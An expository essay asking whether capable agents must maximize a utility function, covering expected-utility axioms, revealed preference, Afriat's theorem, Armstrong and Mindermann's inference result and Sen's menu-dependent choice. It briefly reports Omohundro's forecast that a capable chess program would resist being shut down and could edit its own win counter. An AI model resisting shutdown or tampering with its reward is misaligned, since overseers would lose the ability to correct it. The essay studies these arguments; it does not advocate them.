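# Does capable behaviour require a utility function, or only look like it?

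## Utility functions and the argument that capable agents must have them

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. Economists use utility functions to model how people choose, and since the 2000s some writers on artificial intelligence have used them to forecast how very capable AI systems will behave. Their forecasts rest on the claim that an agent competent enough not to waste its resources must act as though it were maximizing a utility function, whatever its builders intended. An agent here is anything that chooses among options, whether a person, a company or a program. Critics suspect that "maximizing a utility function" only redescribes competent behaviour. The mathematics behind the dispute dates largely from the 1940s, when John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out which patterns of preference a utility function can describe.

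### Preferences and lotteries

An agent weakly prefers A to B if it prefers A or is indifferent between them. When the agent knows which outcome each option leads to, a utility function only has to rank the options in the same order as the agent does. If someone ranks tea above coffee and coffee above water, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent that ranking as well as 1000, 2 and 1 do.

Ranking the outcomes is not enough when the agent is unsure what will happen. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. Suppose that staying dry with free hands has utility 10, staying dry while carrying an umbrella has utility 5, and getting wet has utility 0. The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.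 Taking the umbrella has expected utility 5 whatever the weather, and leaving it has 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the utilities are instead 8, 4 and 2, the outcomes keep the same order, but taking the umbrella has expected utility 4 and leaving it has 4.4, so the walker should leave it. The right choice therefore depends on the gaps between the utilities as well as their order.

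Classical utilitarians such as Jeremy Bentham would have read the gaps as amounts of pleasure or happiness. Decision theorists today mostly treat utility only as a measure of preference, so they need a way to derive the gaps from preferences alone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), Frank Ramsey proposed one in 1926, and von Neumann and Morgenstern later built on the same idea. It uses lotteries, which are options that yield each of several outcomes with a given probability.

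Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C. We offer it a choice between B for certain and a lottery between A and C, and adjust the odds until it is indifferent. Say this happens when the lottery gives a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of C. If we set the utility function u so that u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0, the lottery has expected utility 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. Since the agent is indifferent between the lottery and B, u(B) is also 0.7.

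These numbers also determine what the agent should choose in situations it has never faced. Suppose it is offered either an 80% chance of B or a 50% chance of A, with C otherwise in both cases. The expected utilities are 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 and 0.5, so it should take the gamble on B. The same answer follows without utilities. The agent is indifferent between B and a 70% chance of A, so an 80% chance of B is as good to it as an 80% chance of a 70% chance of A, which is a 56% chance of A and therefore better than a 50% chance. If the agent had been indifferent at 60% instead, the gamble on B would have had an expected utility of 0.48, and it should have taken the gamble on A. It would still have ranked A over B over C, so the ranking alone isn't enough to determine the choice.

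The choice of 1 and 0 for the two ends was arbitrary. If we multiply every utility by 10 and add 5, A, B and C get 15, 12 and 5. The two gambles now have expected utilities of 10.6 and 10, so the agent still takes the one on B. Multiplying by any positive number and adding any constant changes none of the agent's choices, much as converting Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't change how hot it is. Without further assumptions, it is therefore meaningless to ask how much utility an agent has in total, or whether one agent's 0.7 is more than another's.

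### The four axioms

The calculation above took for granted that the agent evaluates lotteries by their expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern derived this from four conditions on preferences, known as axioms:

- Completeness: of any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: an agent who weakly prefers A to B and B to C also weakly prefers A to C.
- Independence: an agent who prefers L to M also prefers a lottery that gives L with some probability, and otherwise N, to a lottery that gives M with the same probability, and otherwise N. This holds whatever N is.
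- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, then some lottery between A and C is better than B and some other lottery between A and C is worse than B. No outcome is so bad that even the tiniest chance of it outweighs everything else.

The mathematician Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, states the theorem for a finite set of outcomes. If an agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms, there is a function $u$ such that the agent weakly prefers lottery $L$ to lottery $M$ exactly when

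$$\sum_{\omega} L(\omega)\,u(\omega) \;\geq\; \sum_{\omega} M(\omega)\,u(\omega),$$

where $L(\omega)$ is the probability that $L$ gives to outcome $\omega$. The function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. The converse also holds: anyone who ranks lotteries by expected utility satisfies all four axioms. A result of this kind, which ties a set of axioms to the existence of a utility function, is a representation theorem.

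The proof generalises the example with the 70% lottery. Continuity, together with the other axioms, guarantees that for every outcome between the best and the worst, the agent finds some mixture of those two equally good. Independence means that replacing the outcome with that mixture inside a larger lottery doesn't change how the agent ranks the larger lottery. After enough replacements, every lottery contains only the best and worst outcomes, and the agent chooses the one with the higher probability of the best.

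People often break these conditions. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on risks from AI, gives a version of the Allais paradox in Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*. Most people prefer $1 million for certain to a 90% chance of $5 million. Most people also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. Let $0 have utility 0. The first preference requires u($1m) > 0.9 × u($5m). The second requires 0.45 × u($5m) > 0.5 × u($1m), and doubling both sides gives 0.9 × u($5m) > u($1m). This contradicts the first inequality, so no utility function over amounts of money fits someone who has both preferences. Together, the preferences violate the independence axiom, because the second pair of gambles is the first pair preceded by a coin toss that leaves the player with nothing half the time.

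### What "has a utility function" can mean

The theorem concerns the pattern of an agent's preferences. Nothing in it requires the agent to do any sums. An agent whose choices match those of an expected utility maximizer, whatever goes on inside it, is an as-if maximizer, and plenty of confusion comes from sliding between this idea and stronger ones. A person who remarks that some system "has a utility function" may be making any of three claims:

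- Description: some utility function fits the choices the system makes.
- Prediction: a simple utility function, fitted to some of the system's choices, forecasts its other choices.
- Computation: the system itself works out utilities and selects actions by comparing them.

A utility function can describe an agent's known preferences without predicting its choices in new circumstances. In the example, once an observer knows that u(B) = 0.7, they can predict the agent's choices between any lotteries on A, B and C, but not its choices involving a new outcome D until someone finds out how the agent ranks D. To predict behaviour in new circumstances, the observer needs a function simple enough to extend to outcomes the agent has not yet faced. Calculating utilities also doesn't guarantee consistent choices, because a program that does so could still have a bug or run out of time.

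A thermostat set to 20 degrees fits a utility function that peaks at 20 degrees. The function also predicts behaviour well in an ordinary house, where opening a window in winter makes the heating come on. But the device only compares a reading with a setting, without computing utilities. Levine imagines connecting its output to an air conditioner instead of a heater. When the temperature drops, the thermostat increases its output, which makes the room colder and leads the thermostat to increase its output again. The function that peaks at 20 degrees now predicts the opposite of what the thermostat does. Some other function would still fit, such as one that rewards switching the output on whenever the reading is low, but it would only restate how the device is wired.

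A conventional chess engine computes a function when it searches through possible moves, scores the positions they lead to and plays towards the best score. It is harder to settle what that function ranges over. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro suggested that a chess program's utility function might be "the total number of games it wins in that future" (Omohundro (2007), in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*). A program that is switched off wins no more games, so Omohundro expected a capable enough program with this function to protect itself from being shut down. A function that scores only board positions does not cover being shut down. A third candidate, from Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the published transcript of a March 2008 talk, is the number stored in an internal register that counts wins. A system that maximized that number, and could edit the register, would have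 no need to play chess. All three functions could fit the same record of well-played games, and they would lead to different behaviour only in situations outside that record.

The Allais choices are evidence that expected utility theory doesn't describe how people choose, at least when the outcomes are sums of money, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the theory mispredicts what people do in many real situations. Even a person whose choices do fit the theory may not be calculating utilities. Yudkowsky's example on Arbital is a hospital administrator called Robert, who has $100 million to spend and cares only about saving as many lives as possible. If Robert succeeds, his spending will look as if he had put a consistent price on a life, leaving aside options too large for the remaining budget. Otherwise he could have saved more people by moving money from one use to another.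 Suppose he accepts every option that costs less than $500,000 per life and rejects every option above $600,000, with none in between. Any price between those two figures fits his choices, but he may not have one in mind. He may think it taboo to price a life at all, and just rearrange the budget until he can't find any further improvement.

### From exploitable agents to a forecast about AI

In talks in 2007 and 2008, Omohundro turned this theory into an argument about machines. The original axioms were conditions that a rational person was supposed to accept on reflection, and Omohundro saw that this gave no reason to expect an AI system that had developed in some complicated way to satisfy them. He argued that a stronger approach would be to show that breaking the axioms harms the agent. So he recast them in terms of "vulnerabilities", meaning anything that uses up an agent's resources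 with no benefit by the agent's own standards. Someone who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley will drive in circles, using up time and fuel without ending up anywhere better. Recast this way, the theorem is that an agent with no vulnerabilities must behave as an expected utility maximizer.

Omohundro argued that an AI system would rid itself of vulnerabilities through self-improvement. He contrasted such a system with a bird that spent a month attacking its own reflection in his family's car bumper. Evolution removes such flaws only where animals run into them, and the bird's ancestors had never encountered shiny bumpers. A system able to inspect and rewrite itself could look for flaws that nothing had yet exposed, and would have a reason to remove them.

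Omohundro held that the way to predict such a system is to look for the actions that most increase its expected utility. He also expected the system itself to compute expected utility. Designers might at first leave its goals "buried, encoded in an algorithm", as he put it, but a system that foresaw changes to its own code would have reason to write those goals out clearly, so that later versions kept to them. The abstract of *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (Omohundro, 2007) accordingly describes self-improving systems as converging on an architecture, which is a claim about their internal structure.

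Yudkowsky's version of the argument assumes less about where the pressure towards consistency comes from. In Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, it can come from programmers who notice their system wasting money, from a training process that rewards better results, or from the system itself. His example is a traveller who pays $50 for each taxi ride round a loop of three cities and ends up where the trip began, $150 poorer. This is a dominated strategy, meaning that an available alternative is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Yudkowsky argues that strong and general optimization should remove dominated strategies wherever a better course is easy to find. He grants that perfect coherence (having preferences that satisfy the axioms) requires too much computation for any real agent. His conclusion is therefore about how agents appear to humans,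 who should not expect to be able to point in advance to a particular inconsistency in a highly optimized system.

People still make this argument. Levine gives a cautious version, in which competition "may" select for agents that are well modelled as maximizing an objective, even if nobody designed them to.

The philosopher Adam Bales has reconstructed the argument, for AI systems roughly as capable as humans or more so, with three premises:

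1. Exploitability. For each of the four axioms, an agent that violates it is open to a money pump, a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it with a sure loss.
2. Avoidance. Advanced AI will not be exploitable in this way.
3. Informativeness. Knowing that advanced AI will behave as if it maximizes expected utility helps people to make useful predictions about what it will do.

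If exploitability and avoidance are both true, advanced AI will satisfy all four axioms and so, by von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, will be an as-if maximizer. Critics dispute exploitability mainly over completeness and continuity, and they doubt avoidance because consistency has drawbacks of its own and competence may not require it. Together, these two premises support a description of the AI's behaviour. Predicting that behaviour also requires informativeness, and the usual objection to informativeness is that some utility function fits any behaviour. None of the premises involves computation. Forecasters can do without it, because an as-if maximizer takes the same actions however it arrives at them, but Omohundro's expectation that AI systems will come to write out and guard their utility functions needs separate support.

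## What choices reveal about preferences

The example of the 70% lottery assumed that someone could find out what the agent prefers. Often an observer sees only the agent's choices and has to infer its preferences from them. A preference inferred from what an agent chose when other options were available is called a revealed preference.

The idea comes from the economist Paul Samuelson, whose *A Note on the Pure Theory of Consumer's Behaviour* appeared in 1938. By then economists had largely given up on utility as a measurable quantity of satisfaction and worked instead with indifference curves, which join combinations of goods that a consumer likes equally well. Samuelson thought the case against utility also applied to the curves. No one could observe their slopes by introspection, and if economists assumed certain slopes only because these led to plausible demand, their explanation of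 demand was circular. Even the newest theory, he wrote, showed "vestigial traces of the utility concept". He proposed to start from purchases and to state what makes them consistent without mentioning minds. Moscati (2019), in *Not a behaviorist*, disputes the common view that Samuelson was a behaviourist who wanted to rid economics of utility altogether, and finds that from about the middle of 1938 he supported a theory of choice based on ordinal utility, which only ranks options.

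### Consistent choices

A choice function gives the option or options that an agent chooses from each menu, or set of available options. Under Samuelson's condition, now called the weak axiom of revealed preference, an agent that chooses x when y is on the menu does not choose y from another menu that includes x, unless it would have been equally content with x there.

A shopper's menu is every bundle of goods that the budget covers. Suppose a loaf costs 1 and a cheese costs 2, and a shopper buys 2 loaves and 4 cheeses for 10. A bundle of 4 loaves and 2 cheeses would have cost 8, so the shopper could afford it but turned it down. The next week a loaf costs 2 and a cheese costs 1, and the shopper buys 4 loaves and 2 cheeses for 10, although 2 loaves and 4 cheeses would have cost 8. Each bundle is revealed preferred to the other, which violates the weak axiom. The shopper could have bought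 the same food over the two weeks for 16 instead of 20 by buying each bundle in the other week.

Checking bundles in pairs does not catch every inconsistency. Here is a record of three purchases from a choice of three goods. The numbers in brackets are the goods' prices and the quantities bought.

| Prices | Bundle bought | Cost of A | Cost of B | Cost of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 2) | A = (1, 0, 2) | 5 | 4 | 6 |
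| (2, 1, 2) | B = (2, 1, 0) | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| (2, 2, 1) | C = (0, 2, 1) | 4 | 6 | 5 |

The buyer took A when B was cheaper, B when C was cheaper, and C when A was cheaper. No two of these bundles are revealed preferred to each other, so the weak axiom holds, but the preferences run in a circle. Samuelson, who proposed the weak axiom, never managed to derive from it everything that ordinal utility theory implies about demand. As Beck (2024) recounts in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, Hendrik Houthakker made the full derivation possible in 1950 by adding further restrictions on choice. His condition, the strong axiom, rules out circles of any length.

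Most tests today use the generalized axiom of revealed preference, a slightly weaker condition that allows for indifference. If a chain of purchases leads from x to y, with each bundle revealed preferred to the next, the axiom rules out buying y when x is strictly cheaper.

Kenneth Arrow in 1959 and Marcel Richter in 1966 extended the theory from shopping to choices of any kind. In Arrow's setting, the observer knows what the agent would choose from every possible menu, and the weak axiom is then enough to rule out cycles. Suppose an agent chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. It must also choose something from the menu of all three. If it chooses only A, it violates the axiom by rejecting C, which it chose over A when only those two were on offer. Choosing only B, only C, or more than one of the three also violates the axiom.

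Richter allowed for any collection of menus, so he needed a condition on chains of choices. Suppose a chain leads from x to y, with each option chosen from a menu that includes the next. If the agent then chooses y from a menu that includes x, it must be willing to choose x from that menu too. Richter proved that this condition holds exactly when some complete and transitive preference relation accounts for all the agent's choices. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom concerns lotteries, so choices among certain outcomes, such as loaves and cheeses, can't show whether an agent satisfies it.

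### Afriat's theorem and the efficiency index

Richter's theorem assumes that the observer knows every option the agent would have been content to take from each menu. A real record usually has only one choice from each of a limited number of menus. Nishimura, Ok and Quah (2013) point out in *A Unified Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* that such a record rules out nothing by itself, because an agent indifferent between all the options could have chosen any of them. Sydney Afriat avoided this problem in 1967 by assuming that a buyer always prefers more to less.

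Let $x^i$ be the bundle bought at prices $p^i$, for $i = 1, \dots, k$, so that $p^i \cdot x^i$ is what the buyer spent. Afriat proved that the record satisfies the generalized axiom if and only if there is a continuous and strictly increasing function $u$ such that, for every purchase $i$,

$$u(x^i) \ge u(x) \quad \text{for every bundle } x \text{ with } p^i \cdot x \le p^i \cdot x^i.$$

In words, no bundle the buyer could have afforded has a higher utility than the one they bought. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) surveys the many results economists have since obtained by adapting the generalized axiom to utility functions with particular properties.

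Afriat also showed how to construct the function. Suppose that the buyer of loaves and cheeses had bought the two bundles the other way round, spending 8 each week when the alternative cost 10. With $a$ loaves and $b$ cheeses, his method can give

$$u(a,b) = \min(a + 2b,\; 2a + b) - 8.$$

Both purchases have a utility of 0, the highest available within the budget. The product $a \times b$ fits the same two purchases. But if a loaf now costs 1, a cheese costs 3 and the buyer has 12 to spend, the first function is highest at 12 loaves and no cheese, while the product is highest at 6 loaves and 2 cheeses. Passing Afriat's test guarantees that some utility function fits the record, but it doesn't show which of the fitting functions will predict the next purchase. In practice, as Beck describes, economists choose a family of functions in advance, estimate the best one from the observed choices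 and use it to forecast the rest. The forecast depends on the family as well as the data.

Few long records of real purchases are perfectly consistent, so Afriat later proposed an index of how badly a record fails. For a given number $e$ between 0 and 1, a purchase counts as revealed preferred only to bundles that cost at most $e$ times what the buyer spent. The index is the highest $e$ at which the record satisfies the generalized axiom. In the original example, the buyer spent 10 each time and turned down a bundle costing 8. When $e$ is 0.9, the limit is 9, so each bundle is still strictly revealed preferred to the other. When $e$ is 0.8, the limit is exactly 8, so the buyer may be indifferent and the violation disappears, which makes the index 0.8. Roughly, the buyer's choices make sense if we allow them to waste up to a fifth of each budget. If the rejected bundles had cost 9.90, the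 index would have been 0.99.

Researchers have used the index on people and, more recently, on language models. A high score is easy to get when prices stay the same and a shopper's income rises every year. Each year's budget then covers everything the shopper could afford the year before, so a shopper who spends it all cannot violate the generalized axiom, whatever they buy. A low score can come from a single careless shopping trip in an otherwise consistent record, because the index depends on the worst violation.

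### Summary of choice or cause of choice

Even when a record passes the test, economists and philosophers disagree about what the fitted function describes. The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer take the most austere position in *The Case for Mindless Economics*. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, take them to hold that choices are the only proper evidence for an economic theory, and that two theories which imply the same choices are the same theory. On this view, a preference is only a summary of choices. In an example from their argument, quoted by Econlib (2006), if drug addicts' purchases generally satisfied the strong axiom, so that some utility function fitted them, it would be absurd to conclude that addicts' brains have no separate functions. A brain with competing systems could still produce orderly purchases.

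The best argument for the behavioural reading is probably the philosopher Johanna Thoma's, in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory* (2021). People choose by habit, on impulse, out of duty or after long thought, and researchers have also applied decision theory fruitfully to rats and pigeons. Thoma argues that a theory that doesn't specify the causes of choice can cover all these cases, provided that the choices are consistent. If preferences had to be particular mental states, the theory would apply only to agents who have those states.

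She adds that the preferences in the theory often don't resemble anything in the chooser's head. One of her examples is a woman who drinks coffee one day because she likes the taste, and tea the next because she has an important meeting and wants to stay calm. To fit both choices with one consistent ranking, a theorist has to rank options such as "coffee on a day without a meeting" and "tea before a meeting". But the woman may not have thought about meetings at all on the first day.

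On the rival view, preferences are states of mind that help explain choices. The philosopher Daniel Hausman identifies a preference with a total comparative evaluation, a judgment that one option is better than another after considering everything relevant. Dietrich and List argue by analogy with other sciences. Archaeologists use pots as evidence for theories about how people lived, and physicists believe in electrons because their best theories require them. The best theories of choice likewise require something that plays the role of preferences, so Dietrich and List conclude that economists should provisionally accept that preferences exist.

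Mentalists also object that a summary of choices cannot explain them. If preferring the vegetarian dish just means choosing it, then a diner who "chose it because she preferred it" chose it because she chose it. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, replies that this objection assumes the wrong account of explanation, and that a theory can explain choices by unifying them. A single ranking that accounts for a thousand purchases is more informative than a list of them, but it doesn't show what would change those purchases.

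The mentalists have a stronger case when it comes to prediction. Dietrich and List point out that explanations that fit all the observed choices can disagree about unobserved ones. One of their examples is Amartya Sen's polite dinner guest, who takes an apple only if it isn't the largest. Beck makes the same point with Thoma's coffee drinker. Suppose we had watched her only on days without meetings. A utility function that always ranks coffee above tea would fit everything we saw, but would fail to predict her choice on the morning of a meeting. Someone who knew why she drank coffee might have predicted the change.

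This is a good reason to look for evidence beyond past choices, but a weaker reason to reject the behavioural reading, which Thoma states in terms of what an agent would choose as well as what it has chosen. On that reading, the coffee-first function is already wrong because the woman would choose tea before a meeting. The mental reading does not imply that anyone calculates utilities, because Dietrich and List identify mental states largely by their role in guiding action, and many different mechanisms could play that role. Neither reading supports the computation claim.

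### Beliefs

Beliefs cause more trouble for an observer who sees only choices. In another of Thoma's examples, Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi, thinking it is avocado. An observer who inferred that Sam likes eating wasabi by the spoonful would predict Sam's later choices badly. Thoma accepts this point, and *In defence of revealed preference theory* (2020) allows what she calls a limited mentalism. The theorist must describe the options as the agent sees them, including any perceived feature whose presence or absence would change the agent's choice. Preference can then still be a pattern in choices between options described this way. Beck objects that these features are precisely the ones the agent cares about, so the theorist has reintroduced motives under another name. Beck seems right that the theorist needs this information, although a behaviourist could say that it is only further facts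 about what the agent would choose.

Even if the observer describes the options correctly, different combinations of beliefs and preferences can lead to the same choices. Suppose that two people each prefer a ticket that pays £10 if it rains tomorrow to one that pays £10 if it stays dry. The first thinks that the chance of rain is 60% and values the money at 10 units of utility whatever the weather, so the tickets have expected utilities of 6 and 4. The second thinks that the chance is 50%, but values the money at 12 units in the rain, when they'd want a taxi, and at 8 in the dry, which gives the same expected utilities. If the second person values every prize 20% more in the rain and 20% less in the dry than the first does, they will agree about every bet on the weather. To tell them apart, an observer has to assume something about how the value of money depends on the weather, or get other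 evidence, such as by asking them how likely rain is.

### Goals and planning errors

An observer who doubts that the agent is rational has a further problem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider a program that tries to infer a person's preferences from their behaviour. To make the task as easy as possible, they give the program an exact model of the person's environment and the person's policy, which is a rule giving their action in every situation. The program can therefore predict everything the person will do.

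The program has to split this policy, $\pi$, into two parts. One is a reward function $R$, which assigns a number to each action in each situation and represents what the person wants. The other is a planner $p$, which turns a reward function into a policy and contains all of the person's skill and mistakes. A pair $(p, R)$ fits the person if $p(R) = \pi$.

Imagine a very strong chess player. Perhaps the player wants to win and picks the best move in every position. Perhaps the player wants to lose and is perfectly perverse, always picking the move that serves this aim worst. Both players make the same moves in every game. In general, for any planner $p$ we can define a reversed planner, $-p$, which does with each reward function what $p$ would do with its negative, so that $(-p)(R) = p(-R)$. It follows that

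$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi.$$

Whenever behaviour fits a rational agent maximising $R$, it fits an agent minimising $-R$ equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function fits any policy $\pi$, given a suitable planner (a map from reward functions to policies). The proof takes one line, because the planner can ignore the reward and produce $\pi$.

Choosing the simplest pair that fits the behaviour does not rule out the perverse chess player, even though that theory sounds needlessly complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that specifies it. Turning $p$ and $R$ into $-p$ and $-R$ takes only a couple of minus signs, so the two pairs are about equally simple.

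Some absurd pairs may even be simpler than the true one. One combines a planner that ignores rewards with a reward of zero for everything. Another gives a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else, and adds a planner that chooses the highest immediate reward. Each takes only a line or two of code beyond the policy. No pair that fits can be much shorter than the policy, since running the pair produces the policy. A realistic account of a human being would probably need to be longer, because it would have to specify, for example, why irrelevant numbers seem to sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this claim about the realistic account as a conjecture. Their results on simplicity also depend on using a reasonable programming language, because someone could always invent a language in which the true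 pair was a single symbol.

More observation cannot help, because the program already has the complete policy. It also needs assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. They argue that people must share some of these, since we often agree about what someone else wants and where that person has gone wrong. A program without them could do a lot of harm when acting on a person's behalf. If it settled on $-R$, it would try to bring about what the person most wanted to avoid.

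The pairs imply the same behaviour, so the choice between them doesn't affect predictions about the agent until its planning changes. If training removed both chess players' planning errors, the one who wanted to win would play as before, and the one who wanted to lose would start losing on purpose. Omohundro's forecast is about systems that find and remove their own flaws, so it depends on which parts of their behaviour are flaws and which reflect their goals. A complete record of such a system's behaviour before it improved itself would not be enough to tell them apart.

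## Choices that depend on the menu

The economist Amartya Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argued that we can't identify an agent's mistakes just by finding two choices that contradict each other, as the weak axiom seems to allow. He held that choices are neither consistent nor inconsistent until we know something beyond the choices themselves, such as the chooser's aims, values or norms, and he called the idea of purely internal consistency "essentially confused". His argument rests on a few everyday cases of menu-dependence, in which the ranking of two options changes when a third is added or removed. The people in these cases violate the standard conditions but seem sensible.

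### Contraction and expansion

Let $C(S)$ be the options that an agent would be content to choose from a menu $S$, and suppose that a larger menu $T$ contains everything in $S$. Sen had earlier divided the weak axiom into two conditions:

- Contraction, or α: if $x \in S$ and $x \in C(T)$, then $x \in C(S)$. If the agent would choose an option from the larger menu, it would still choose that option when the menu shrinks around it.
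- Expansion, or β: if $x$ and $y$ are both in $C(S)$, then $x \in C(T)$ if and only if $y \in C(T)$. If the agent would be equally content with either of two options from the smaller menu, a larger menu can't make one of them acceptable and the other not.

The fastest runner in a school is also the fastest in their own class, as α requires. If two runners tie for fastest in their class, either both are also the fastest in the school or neither is, as β requires. When there are finitely many options and we know what the agent would choose from every menu, a utility function fits the choices if and only if both conditions hold.

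In the first of Sen's cases, a dinner guest sees one apple left in the basket and politely takes nothing. If there had been a second apple, she would have taken the first. She would choose that apple from the larger menu but not from the smaller one, which breaks α.

Another guest always takes the second-largest slice of cake. Offered a small slice and a medium one, he takes the small one. If the plate also holds a large slice, he takes the medium one. This breaks α too, because he chooses the medium slice from all three but not from the smaller two. Each time someone adds an even larger slice, he moves up by one and breaks α again.

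In the third case, someone accepts a distant acquaintance's invitation to tea. She would have stayed at home if the acquaintance had offered a choice of tea or cocaine. This breaks α because, given the larger menu but not the smaller one, she would choose to stay at home.

All three examples satisfy β, which applies only when the agent would be content with either of two options from the smaller menu. But they break another expansion condition, γ, which says that an option the agent would choose from each of two menus must also be acceptable when the menus are combined. The first guest would turn down either apple if it were the only one, so γ implies that she could turn down both when both are offered, but she takes one. The cake eater chooses the small slice over the medium one and over the large one, but not when all three are on the plate. The third person prefers tea to staying at home,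 and would presumably prefer tea to cocaine if those were the only options, but she doesn't choose tea when all three are available.

### Norms, information and the act of choosing

The three cases have the same form but arise for different reasons. In *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality*, Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu (2009) distinguish cases where the agent's criterion depends on the menu from cases where only the agent's information does. Explaining what is wrong with taking the last apple, or the largest slice, requires mentioning what else was on offer.

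Other criteria besides politeness also depend on the menu. In 1957 Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa described an arbitrator who considers how far each party falls short of the most it could have had. Suppose two people must agree on payoffs that add up to at most 10, and the arbitrator wants both to fall short by the same amount. Each could have had 10, so each gets 5. Now suppose a new rule caps the second person's payoff at 5. The equal split is still possible, but it would give the second person the most they could have had and leave the first 5 short. The arbitrator therefore awards 7.5 to the first person and 2.5 to the second, so that both are 2.5 short. This breaks α, because the arbitrator has dropped the equal split even though the rule removed only options the arbitrator had not chosen.

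The invitation to tea is different because the guest's aim, to avoid the company of drug users, doesn't depend on the menu. She only learns something about her host from the offer of cocaine. Luce and Raiffa describe a similar case in which a diner orders fish instead of steak until the waiter mentions that the kitchen also has snails and frog's legs. In the diner's experience only good restaurants serve those, and he trusts only a good restaurant to cook steak, so he switches.

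Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, explain the tea case by separating the items on the menu from their consequences. "Tea" could mean tea with someone who uses cocaine or tea with someone who doesn't. Suppose the guest assigns these outcomes utilities of 0 and 10, and assigns 5 to staying at home. If she at first thinks there is a 10% chance that her host uses cocaine, accepting has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 = 9, so she goes. Once the host has offered cocaine, accepting has an expected utility of 0, so she stays at home. She maximizes expected utility with the same utility function both times, and violates α only because "tea" stood for two different lotteries.

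Sen also described cases in which people value the act of choosing. Someone might fast when there is plenty to eat but accept a meagre meal when there is nothing else, because going without food is only a fast if one could have eaten well. A reader in an authoritarian state might pick the official newspaper when a dissident one is also on sale, but refuse to read any paper once the government bans the dissident one, because the reader objects to having the choice made for them.

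These reasons lead to different predictions. Baccelli (2013), in *Le comportement et le concept de choix*, points out that the order of the menus matters in the tea case. If the host offers cocaine first and later invites the same guest to tea alone, she still knows what sort of host it is and stays at home, so her choices no longer conflict. But the polite guest becomes reluctant again when an apple is taken out of the basket. Her reluctance also depends on who else is waiting. If her host has already been served, Baccelli notes, she can take the last apple without being rude. She then chooses differently from the same menu on different occasions, so no choice function defined on menus of fruit describes her.

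### Redescribing the options

An obvious reply to Sen is that he has described the options badly. The polite guest first chooses between nothing and *taking the last apple*, and then between nothing and *taking one of two apples*. If nothing has a utility of 0, taking the last apple −1, and taking one of two apples 1, she maximizes utility both times. Johanna Thoma's version of revealed preference theory already requires this sort of description.

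Redescribing the options doesn't have to make the conditions impossible to violate. Baccelli labels the slices of cake by rank instead of physical size, so the guest faces "largest and second-largest" or "largest, second-largest and third-largest". The guest takes the second-largest each time, as α requires. He could still have violated α, for example by taking the third-largest slice from a plate of five and the second-largest from a plate of three.

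Whether choices from different menus conflict depends on how finely the theorist divides the options. Bhattacharyya and colleagues propose that, for each option, the theorist should state which menus leave it unchanged in the respects that matter to the agent. For the polite guest, an apple from a basket of two and an apple from a basket of six are the same option, but the last apple is a different one. If every menu leaves every option unchanged, the result is the ordinary theory. At the other extreme, if an option counts as different on every menu, no two choices can conflict. Hudík observes in *When x Becomes x′* that choice theorists have no systematic account of when an option stays the same from one menu to another, and rely on intuition and skill at modelling.

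The philosopher John Broome proposed a limit. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, explains it with Broome's example of a man called Maurice. Given the choice, Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome, would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, and would rather go mountaineering than stay at home. His preferences seem to run in a circle. Maurice replies that staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering would make him look like a coward, whereas staying at home when he could have gone to Rome would not. If those are two separate outcomes, he has a consistent ranking:

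1. Staying at home instead of visiting Rome
2. Visiting Rome
3. Mountaineering
4. Staying at home instead of mountaineering

Broome worries that anyone could escape a charge of intransitivity in this way. Under his principle of individuation, two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. He also considers an alternative rule that lets theorists divide outcomes as finely as they like, but requires the agent to be indifferent between two outcomes unless some difference between them justifies a preference.

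The polite guest should pass Broome's test, because consideration for others is a good reason to distinguish the last apple from one of two. But someone might take an apple whenever the number of fruits in the bowl is even and a pear whenever it is odd, without being able to give any reason for it. Redescribing the apple as "an apple from an even-numbered bowl" would make these choices consistent, but it's hard to see how evenness could justify a preference, so they still count as inconsistent.

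Broome's principle makes the axioms testable again, but only if we first judge which differences can justify a preference. No record of choices contains that judgment, so the principle supports Sen's view that consistency depends on something outside the choices. The principle is also a problem for anyone who thinks, like David Hume, that all preferences are rational so long as they fit together. Broome argued that such a person must either accept limits on what it is rational to prefer or admit that transitivity rules out nothing.

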